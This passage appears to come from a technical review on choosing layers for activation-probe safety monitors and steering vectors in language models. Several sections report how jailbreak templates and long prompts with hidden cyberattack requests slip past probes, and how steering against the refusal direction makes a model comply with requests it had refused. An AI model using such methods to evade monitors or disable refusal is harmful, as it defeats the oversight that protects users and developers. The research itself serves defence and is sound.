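For the last column, Sim and Park used six benchmarks to train and to select the single layer, then tested on the seventh, repeating this for each benchmark. Compared with using a single layer, combining logistic-regression scores from all layers improves the AUROC by 0.013 on familiar benchmarks and by 0.047 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar benchmarks therefore makes it easy to underestimate the benefit of combining layers.

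To find out which part of the signal matters, they split the 39 numbers into groups. Numbers that describe a prompt's position, such as the share of layers where it lies on the unsafe side, had an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar benchmarks and 0.898 on unfamiliar ones. Numbers that describe movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next had AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.795. A harmful prompt is therefore easier to recognise by its position on the unsafe side across many layers than by a sudden shift at one layer.

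The best way to measure position changed when the three hardest benchmarks were new to the monitor. Using only distances to the class averages then worked better than the full method, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.821. It also caught more harmful prompts at a 5% false alarm rate (37.5% compared with 29.1%), though it still missed most of them. Logistic regression separated the training classes much more sharply than the class averages did, but it kept only 31% of that separation on the new benchmarks, while the class averages kept about 95%.

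### Failures that another layer does not fix

All of these monitors except the ones that pool over tokens read only the last token of the prompt, which is a weakness. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested such probes on three chat models. The probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. When Doda wrapped the same kind of request in jailbreak templates, which surround it with role play or other misleading instructions, detection fell to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B, 87% in Mistral-7B and 64% in OLMo3-7B.

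Lowering the cut-off would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Making the probe up to 16 times wider didn't reliably help either.

Doda could locate the original request inside the prompt in 279 missed jailbreaks. In all of them, the same probe gave a high score at the request but a low score at the last token. The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because harmless prompts also contain high-scoring tokens. A monitor that used the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged all the jailbreaks and all the harmless questions.

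A method that follows the whole sequence provides better evidence that the earlier tokens contain usable information. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted one simple sequence model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, without any jailbreaks. For a prompt with compressed activations z₁ to z_T, the score is

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)].

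This method caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless questions. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, and it still needs testing on jailbreaks of controlled length and against attackers who know how it works. The main experiments varied the probe's size and token position but not its layer, so a last-token probe at another layer might catch some of the missed jailbreaks.

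Token pooling has an even larger effect in long prompts. If 20 harmful tokens each score 4 and 9,980 harmless tokens each score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for an entirely harmless prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, saw this dilution in practice. The four probes below read the same layer and saw no long prompts in training, but their results on long prompts with a hidden request for a cyberattack were very different:

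- A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks.
- An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.
- A probe that took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest one missed 3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.
- One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens in the entire prompt missed none, but raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts.

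Reading a different layer also can't fix a probe that learned the wrong distinction from its training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is in real use. At all ten depths tested, from layer 8 to layer 31, ordinary probes mistook more than 94% of real-use prompts for tests when the prompts were formatted like a benchmark. Probes retrained on paired examples, in which the format no longer revealed the answer, made the intended distinction at every depth.

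### What it costs to read one layer or all of them

Computing time is rarely a good reason to read only one layer. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. A linear probe needs one multiplication per number, so for each token it needs

- 8,192 multiplications at one layer, and
- 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 multiplications at all layers.

The model performs about 70 billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each parameter. The single-layer probe adds about one multiplication for every 8.5 million of these, and the all-layer probe adds about one for every 107,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 6,100 times as many multiplications as the all-layer probe.

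Training is more demanding if engineers store the activations. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 16 kilobytes for one layer and 1.3 megabytes for all 80. A training set of 8,000 conversations with 200 tokens each would need 26 gigabytes for one layer or 2.1 terabytes for all 80. Averaging over tokens before saving makes both figures 200 times smaller, but it prevents the probe from learning which tokens matter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recommends recomputing activations during training, because moving stored ones takes longer.

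More elaborate monitors slow the model down more. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's test, processing a prompt and producing one token took 26 milliseconds without a monitor, 31 with the simple learned weights and 40 with the attention version. When an 8-billion-parameter guard model ran first, the total was 123 milliseconds. The test produced only one token, so the probes would add proportionally less time to a long response.

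### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described production probes in papers published in January 2026, and their experiments used layers differently. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues built a linear probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards. With the cut-off set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse.

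The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange as well. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a larger classifier on everything. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the production probe also reads every layer.

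Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a probe that reads a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They focused on how the probe combines tokens, and they say they did not evaluate probes that read every layer. The table compares their selected probe, which uses ten-token windows, with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

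| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. These findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini products, but the error rates come from the research datasets, not live traffic.

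The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the models, types of misuse and tests all differ. Anthropic's comparison favours reading every layer, as do Sim and Park's results on open models. The extra computation is negligible for a linear probe. Google DeepMind's results show that a monitor that reads a single middle layer can still be useful if its probe combines tokens well.

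## Which layer should a steering vector change?

A steering vector often works in only part of a network, whereas a monitor can read almost any layer from the middle onwards. Which part works depends on what the vector is supposed to change. Engineers usually have to add the vector in the last quarter of a language model's layers to make the model produce a particular next word, but they have to add it earlier to change how the model judges a text. That earlier layer is sometimes well before the one where a probe reads the same concept best.

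### How to build, scale and add a steering vector

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues developed on Llama 2 chat models. It starts from multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy. Each question p goes through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (y⁺) and once by the letter of the answer that doesn't (y⁻). Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, define the vector for layer ℓ as the average difference between the activations at the answer letter:

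v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ [h_ℓ(p, y⁺) − h_ℓ(p, y⁻)],

where N is the number of questions. This is a difference of means on matched pairs, so whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out. While the model runs, engineers add the vector, multiplied by a number m, to the activations at that layer. With m = 1, the activation moves by the average gap between the two classes. A negative m pushes it the other way.

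Some researchers scale the steering vector by this gap or by the activation's length, while others give every vector the same length, which makes their results hard to compare. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker steer, activations have a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A vector of length 5 would be half as long as the activation in Llama and about 0.01% as long in Gemma.

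Steering at an early layer leaves many later layers that can use the change, but those layers can also distort it, and the model may not yet represent the concept in a form that matches the vector. Steering at a late layer affects the output almost directly, and little computation remains to turn the change into more than a preference for certain words.

The size of the side effects also depends on depth. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measured how far small random pushes shift the output scores of the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B on arithmetic prompts. A push of a given length shifted the scores 2.5 times as much at layer 18 as at layer 24.

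### Steering towards a single word

That study concentrates on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "2 + 5 =". It uses the logit lens to predict where steering will work. For N prompts with correct next tokens t₁ to t_N, the linear accuracy of layer ℓ is

A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) · (number of prompts i for which the lens's top token at layer ℓ is t_i).

A second score, A_mlp, is the same accuracy after a small trained neural network has corrected the activation. These two scores and the sensitivity to random pushes make up what the study calls the linear accessibility profile. The scores define three regimes:

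- If A_mlp is low, the activations don't yet contain the answer in a usable form, and no steering method should work.
- If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the information is present but not in a form that the output step can use. Adding a difference of means should fail, though a more elaborate method might succeed.
- If A_lin is high, adding a difference of means should work.

Arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B passes from the second regime to the third within a few layers.

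| Layer (counted from 0) | A_lin | A_mlp |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 |

The lens gives the right answer for about 3 of the 831 sums at layer 20 and about 570 at layer 23. To test steering, the study subtracted the mean activation for all other sums from the mean activation for sums whose answer is 9, then added the difference while the model worked on the other sums. This raised the probability of "9" most at layer 23, by 13 percentage points.

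The proposed explanation is that the output step is roughly linear. If C stands for this step, then adding a vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering should therefore work if C(d) gives the target token a high score. For the continents vector, the target had the third-highest score in the vocabulary, and steering raised its probability by 20 percentage points. For the vector for even and odd numbers, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the word "odd", and steering had almost no effect. The approximation leaves out all the layers between the change and the output, so it explains steering in late layers much better than steering in early ones.

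In five models, each tested on 23 or 24 two-way concepts such as hot and cold, a concept's highest A_lin had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detects and steering never affects. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three.

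The lens is less impressive for choosing a layer. Within a concept, A_lin and the steering effect correlate at 0.63 to 0.92 across layers, but both rise with depth. The pooled correlation in Gemma-2-2B was 0.51 after controlling for depth. Always steering the next-to-last layer would have worked nearly as well as using the lens. It matched the lens's choice for three of the five kinds of task and had 92% and 79% of its effect for the other two.

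Probe accuracy was a much worse guide to which layer to steer. A logistic regression probe scored above 93% at every layer for all five kinds of task, yet steering the early layers had no effect. On arithmetic, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 11 percentage points, close to the 13 at the best steering layer. But on sequences such as days of the week, it raised the probability by only 0.4 points, compared with 35 at the best steering layer.

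The study's description of the second regime as nonlinear encoding is too strong. At layer 22, a tuned lens, which applies only a linear map and an offset, raised the accuracy on geography from 0.26 to 0.70. A linear map could therefore read much of the missing information, though it was not in the coordinates that the output step uses. The tuned lens was still worse for choosing which layer to steer, since it found the best layer for only one of the five kinds of task.

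Engineers often steer the middle layer by default, but this can fail completely for facts. The study steered prompts about London with a vector from "London" to "Paris". At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle layer, the completion did not change. In OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, steering likewise worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

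In Gemma-2-2B, A_lin was zero at every layer for "dangerous" and "safe", the concepts closest to safety, and steering had almost no effect. This does not prove that danger can't be steered, because the test measured only whether the model would complete a sentence with one of those two words.

### Steering a judgement

Bajwa and Poesio measured something less direct. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a transcript in which the assistant behaves honestly, for example, and asked whether the assistant was being deceptive. Let D be the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". The normalised indirect effect is

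NIE = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without),

where "without" and "with" refer to unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour. Suppose D is −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.4 for deceptive ones. If steering raises D for the honest transcripts to −0.1, the NIE is 0.5/1.0, so the model's judgement has moved half of the way.

To find the best layers, one study added each layer's difference of means at a strength of one gap, one layer at a time. The effect was spread over several layers, so the study selected the five neighbouring layers with the highest total effect.

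| Behaviour | Best layers for steering | Best layer for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 11–15 (34–47%) | 12 (38%) |
| High stakes | 6–10 (19–31%) | 20 (63%) |
| Sycophancy | 6–10 (19–31%) | 19 (59%) |

For high stakes and sycophancy, the best steering layers end nine or ten layers before the best detection layer. The design of the test may explain part of this gap. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the tokens of the transcript, but the model answers at the final token of the question. Steering can affect the answer only if attention carries the change to that token in a later layer, and near the end of the network too few layers remain for this. A probe that reads the transcript doesn't depend on this step, so it can still work in late layers. Steering the final token as well might make later layers more effective.

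Steering that changed the model's judgement often didn't change its own behaviour. In a second test, Bajwa and Poesio steered every token while the model wrote replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies from 1 to 10. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes by two gaps produced an NIE of 1.34, more than the full difference between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts, but the score for treating the situation as serious rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. In role-playing scenarios, steering by two gaps along the deception vector gave an NIE of 0.35, but the deception score stayed at 6.7.

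There were exceptions. On messages like those in the training data, the high-stakes vector raised the behaviour score from 4.1 to 7.5. For sycophancy about arithmetic, one gap raised the score from about 1 to 9.4, although the NIE fell to −0.92. The coherence score in that case was only 4.2 out of 10, so damaged text may account for some of the increase.

These results are weak evidence that steering can't change behaviour, because Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers for their effect on judgement. They did not repeat the layer sweep for behaviour, which might respond to steering at a different depth. Each score is also an average of only 24 replies, and nobody compared the scores with human ratings.

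Steering five layers at once may have added to the damage. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so adding one gap at each of five layers can move the activation up to about five gaps by the last of these layers. At two gaps, coherence on the real conversations fell from 6.2 to 3.9, and on the sycophancy tests it fell to 1.0, the lowest possible score.

All these experiments also try to induce a behaviour in transcripts or prompts that lack it. Safety engineers more often want to suppress a behaviour, and Bajwa and Poesio note that suppression needs separate evaluation.

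Sadeghi and Becker showed a clearer change in behaviour. They steered three models towards "unknown" at 44% of the depth while the models answered trivia questions. When a model had been giving a wrong answer inconsistently, steering made it say it didn't know 18 to 44 percentage points more often. When it had been repeating the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. A random vector with the same side effect on neutral text produced an increase of 1 to 9 points in the inconsistent cases, so most of the change there came from the direction of the steering vector.

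### Refusal and other behaviours in between

Steering can change refusal over a wider range of layers than it can change facts. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. At several layers, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer for contrastive activation addition (CAA) by steering at every layer and comparing the effects. Both groups selected layers by the effect of steering, not by probe accuracy.

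*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* includes a small test of refusal steering across the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer chat model, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. In layers 0 to 2, the refusal direction separated the two groups with 65% to 88% accuracy, but steering did nothing or slightly reduced compliance. In layers 8 to 15, both separation and steering were strong. Subtracting half of the vector at layer 13 made the model comply with requests it had refused, while the same change at layer 0 left the replies identical. Twice the full vector produced repetitive text.

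The middle layer therefore works for refusal, although it failed for facts. But this sweep does not test the logit lens, because the study used the separation between the two groups instead of A_lin. The study also cites Anthropic's work on directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions affect the model's behaviour and are concentrated in the middle to late layers.

Vectors for other behaviours can weaken refusal by accident. Li and colleagues steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then tried two simple jailbreaks on them. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

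The effect depended mainly on how much a steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction. In all but the smallest of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed the success rate. The most prominent refusal direction was in the same range of layers where the traits were easiest to steer, so steering at another layer may not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues reduced the effect by removing each vector's component along the refusal direction.

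### Why do the best layers differ so much?

The studies differ in models, concepts and measurements, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters. Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep is more informative because it covers two concepts in the same three models. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after a review excerpt followed by "Overall, the experience was".

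The table gives the effect of the difference of means. The two concepts have different units, so only the changes with depth are comparable.

| Relative depth | Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | Truth, Qwen3.5-9B | Truth, Gemma-3-12B | Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 31% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
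| 44% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 56% | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| 63% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 88% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 0.56 |

Steering changes truthfulness most at 31% to 44% of the model's depth and hardly at all after about 60%. Sentiment remains easy to steer almost to the last layer, although the effect in Gemma declines from about the midpoint. The allowed side effect varies somewhat between layers, but that is unlikely to explain why the curves for truthfulness and sentiment differ so much in the same models.

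A plausible explanation is that positive sentiment corresponds to a set of words, such as "great" and "excellent", whose scores a late vector can raise directly. Truth has no such set because which answer is true depends on the question, so later layers have to combine a truth vector with information about the question. The same distinction would explain why the layers are late for arithmetic and capital cities but early for judging a transcript. Refusal would fall in between, because it has typical opening words but also depends on an assessment of the request.

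Sadeghi and Becker do not draw this conclusion, and token positions could explain some of the difference between the other two studies. To test it directly, researchers could steer one behaviour in one model, one layer at a time and always at the same tokens. For each layer, they would measure the next word, the model's judgement and its written replies.

In the same sweep, the best probe direction for truthfulness still had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.96 at 63% of the depth in all three models, but steering there had lost most of its effect. A model can evidently still carry information about truth after the point where changing it would affect the answer.

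### Why the best probe direction is a poor steering vector

Even at a layer where both probing and steering work, the best direction for probing differs from the best direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found this in 59 of their 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means didn't steer the model at all.

At the layers chosen in advance, the best probe directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the difference of means was better for steering truthfulness. When the side effect on neutral text was the same, a direction at or close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means.

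A simple approximation accounts for most of this loss. Suppose that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means, Δμ. If a_w and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the probe direction w and Δμ reach the same side effect, then

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_w / a_Δμ) · cos(w, Δμ).

In the experiments, the cosine similarity between the probe direction and Δμ was typically between 0.25 and 0.46. The side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the expected effect is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, or 42%. The rest of the push has no useful effect or disturbs something else.

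The approximation correctly predicted which directions steer best in all six combinations of model and concept, although it underestimated the effect in Gemma. Sentiment was the only concept for which the best probe direction at first steered about as well as the difference of means, largely because the probe and the steering test used different texts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, directions near the probe end had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means.

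Engineers who want to monitor and steer the same concept should therefore compute a separate vector for each task, even if they use the same layer for both.

### Can vectors from distant layers point the same way?

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors to try to make models admit in their written reasoning when a hint has influenced them. The prompts hint at a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favours it. For each type of hint, the researchers chose the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention the hint.

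The table gives the results for Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, on difficult science questions.

| Type of hint | Layer | Probe AUROC | Increase in mentions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip for cheating the grader | 7 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Answer in hidden metadata | 12 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Professor's opinion | 15 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Improperly obtained answer | 41 | 0.64 | 18 |

The vectors from layers 12, 15 and 41 point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, while random vectors would have similarities within a few hundredths of zero. A direction for mentioning hints may therefore persist through more than half of the network. The vector from layer 7 does not share this direction, and two smaller models have no consistent alignment across hints.

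The vectors may fail to align partly because they were compared at different depths. When Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from template-based texts at one common middle layer, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 in all three models. The shared template probably raises those figures.

The probe's AUROC was again a poor predictor of the steering effect. Steering had the smallest effect at the layer with the highest AUROC and the largest at layer 41. However, each vector was tested only at its own layer, so the type of hint, rather than the layer, could explain the difference.

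There is also some doubt about whether the direction caused these effects. On MMLU questions, where steering worked best, mentions of the hint rose by 26 to 28 points whether the vector had a length of 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Vectors from another construction method were almost at right angles to the difference of means, yet worked about as well. The vectors were also probably tiny relative to the activations, judging by Sadeghi and Becker's figure for activation length at layer 21 of the same model. The experiments did not include the natural control, a random vector of the same length. The evidence that the vectors point in similar directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that this direction controls whether the model mentions a hint.

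### Finding a steering layer

The most direct way to choose a layer is to test steering at every layer, but this requires a separate run for each one. Li and colleagues did this on harmless prompts, with multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, and kept the range of layers where steering had a strong effect. The logit lens needs only one run per prompt, so it takes about 30 times less compute for a 32-layer model. It is a reasonable way to narrow down the layers first if the target is a particular word.

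LayerNavigator, an automatic method from 2025, also avoids the sweep. It gives each layer the score

S_ℓ = D_ℓ + C_ℓ,

where D_ℓ measures how well the activations separate examples with and without the behaviour, and C_ℓ measures how consistently the individual pairs differ in the same direction. Both terms describe the activations and not the result of steering, so the score could have the same blind spot as a probe.

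The score is also sensitive to wording. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested the score on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and six character traits, including conscientiousness. When they altered the example questions with synonyms, small spelling changes or substituted words, while keeping the meaning close, the layer with the highest score moved by up to 17 positions.

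Le and Le also kept the vector and layer fixed and searched for rewordings of the questions that would make steering fail. The share of questions on which steering still pushed in the intended direction fell by up to 64%. A layer sweep on one clean set of prompts can therefore miss failures that would appear when ordinary users make typos or phrase the same question differently.

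## Does the depth profile hold as models grow?

Within a model family, the broad shape of the depth profile usually stays the same as models grow, and abstract properties often become easier to read. The relative depth of the best layer is less consistent. For safety-relevant concepts, it is earlier in larger models in some comparisons but shows no steady shift in others.

The effect of model size is hard to isolate partly because a larger model can be wider, deeper or both. GPT-2 XL has about as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B but twice as many layers. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, but the larger model's activations have 2,048 numbers instead of 1,024, so comparing the two can't show what extra layers do.

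### The shape within model families

Valeriani and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they measured three sizes of a protein model and three sizes of an image model in the same way.

| Model | Parameters | Highest intrinsic dimension | Dimension after the peak | Highest overlap with image classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 20 | 5–7 | n/a |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 25 | 5–7 | n/a |
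| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 32 | 5–7 | n/a |
| Image GPT | 76 million | 25 | No clear minimum | 0.15 |
| Image GPT | 455 million | 28 | 22 | 0.27 |
| Image GPT | 1.4 billion | 32 | 22 | 0.35 |

In ESM-2, the dimension at the peak grows with model size, but the dimension at the plateau hardly changes, even though activation vectors have 480 numbers in the smallest model and 2,560 in the largest. The plateau's dimension therefore probably reflects how much the proteins vary rather than the length of the activation vectors.

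In Image GPT, the overlap with image classes more than doubles as the model grows, but its peak stays at about 40% depth. The peak also becomes sharper, so reading the wrong layer reduces the overlap more in the larger versions.

Skean and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the mid-depth dip in entropy deepens with size. They also measured curvature, which describes how sharply the path from one token's activation to the next turns. If z_k is the activation of token k and v_k = z_(k+1) − z_k is the step to the next token, the curvature of a prompt with n tokens is the average angle between successive steps:

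C = (1/(n − 2)) Σ_k arccos[ v_(k+1)·v_k / (‖v_(k+1)‖ ‖v_k‖) ].

Curvature is 0° when the tokens lie on a straight line and 90° when each step is at right angles to the last. Larger models had lower curvature, and small changes to a prompt, such as swapped characters, affected their activations less. Skean and colleagues conclude that larger models filter noise better and capture longer-range connections. However, the largest model in this comparison has only 1 billion parameters.

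Cheng and colleagues found the dimension peak in their main Pythia model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and also in a smaller and a larger one. Probes for grammar and meaning followed the same pattern in all three.

The peak's position is less regular. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak starts earlier in models that predict text better, as larger models usually do. But this correlation is weak evidence that the peak moves earlier with size, because their five models all have 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters.

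The brain-response study by Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello allows a more direct comparison of model sizes. From the smallest to the largest version tested, the peak moved somewhat deeper in Pythia and somewhat earlier in OPT.

The relative depth of output alignment probably changes less with model size than that of an abstract concept, since the last layers have to produce a token in a model of any size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applied the logit lens to prompts with one-token answers in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers and rose sharply in the final quarter.

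### Do safety-relevant concepts appear earlier in larger models?

Bajwa and Poesio compared the layers they selected in Llama-3.1-8B with those other researchers had used in Llama-3.3-70B. The table adds two predictions for the larger model. A concept should appear at the same layer number if it takes a fixed number of layers to develop, or at the same relative depth if it takes a fixed share of the network.

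| Concept | Layer used in the 8B model | Prediction from a fixed number | Prediction from a fixed share | Layer used in the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 of 32 (38%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 30 of 80 (38%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| High stakes | 20 of 32 (63%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 50 of 80 (63%) | 31 of 80 (39%) |

Both layers in the 70-billion-parameter model fall between the two predictions. At face value, these concepts appear after more layers than in the smaller model, but after a smaller share of the model's total depth.

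This is weak evidence for a shift, because only Bajwa and Poesio selected layers with a difference of means. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes detected truth less accurately than logistic regression in a model with 7 billion parameters, but about as accurately in models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The choice of method may therefore affect the two Llama models differently.

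The deception profile is also fairly flat. In the smaller model, it is close to its maximum by 34% depth, only 7 percentage points deeper than the layer used in the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio leave testing their method on a 70-billion-parameter model to future work.

Tsatsos used the same rule to select eight layers for harmful-request probes in each of three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the median and full range of the selected layers for each model.

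| Model | Layers | Median selected layer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 18 (64%) | 17–27 (61–96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 40 (83%) | 27–45 (56–94%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 (67%) | 29–47 (45–73%) |

As the models grow, the median layer moves deeper and then back. The range for the 14-billion-parameter model includes the medians of the other two, so these differences may be due to chance. The models also differ in more than size, since the smallest specialises in mathematics and Tsatsos ran the largest with 4-bit weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median was layer 17 of 32 (53%), so models of similar size from different families can differ by 11 percentage points.

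In the vision-language models that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied, the safety verdict didn't move to earlier layers with size either. It reached the final token slightly deeper in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one, although the two models also come from different families.

### A sweep across seven models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be wrong. The table gives the relative depth at which a probe worked best at the token position just before the answer begins, and the highest probe AUROC at that position or any of the next four. It also gives the AUROC of a simpler method that uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answer's tokens.

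| Model | Layers | Best depth before the answer | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 12 | 9% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 45% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 47% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 59% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 25% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

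Roy and colleagues say that the best depth varies systematically with scale and architecture. Within Pythia, however, the best depth goes from 45% to 0%, then to 47% and 25%, with no steady trend. They warn that the 0% result may come from an error in how they extracted the activations. Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost the same size, yet their best depths are 60 percentage points apart.

Some of this variation is probably noise. For a probe that only guesses, the standard error of the AUROC is about

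√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12·n₁·n₂)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Pythia-160M answered about 48 of the 500 questions correctly, which gives a standard error of 0.044. For Pythia-6.9B, with about 219 correct answers, it is 0.026. When the probes are this weak, a difference of a few hundredths can easily change which layer comes first.

### Does the signal get stronger?

McKenzie and colleagues trained high-stakes probes on three models, testing every fifth layer in each to choose one. The average AUROC on six outside datasets was 0.887 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 in Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the gain is between the 8B and 27B models, although these belong to different families. They report the scores without saying which layers they chose in the two smaller models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the best depth changed.

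When asked directly whether a conversation was high-stakes, the models improved more with size than the probe did. Their AUROC rose from 0.877 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.929 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The probe did slightly better than prompting at the smaller size but worse at the larger one.

Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC of the confidence method rose by 0.186, while the best probe's rose by 0.077. In both studies, the model's output improved as a source of information faster than a single-layer probe did. Larger models may represent more about a situation than such a probe can extract, so a probe that works well on a small model may fall behind other monitors on a larger one.

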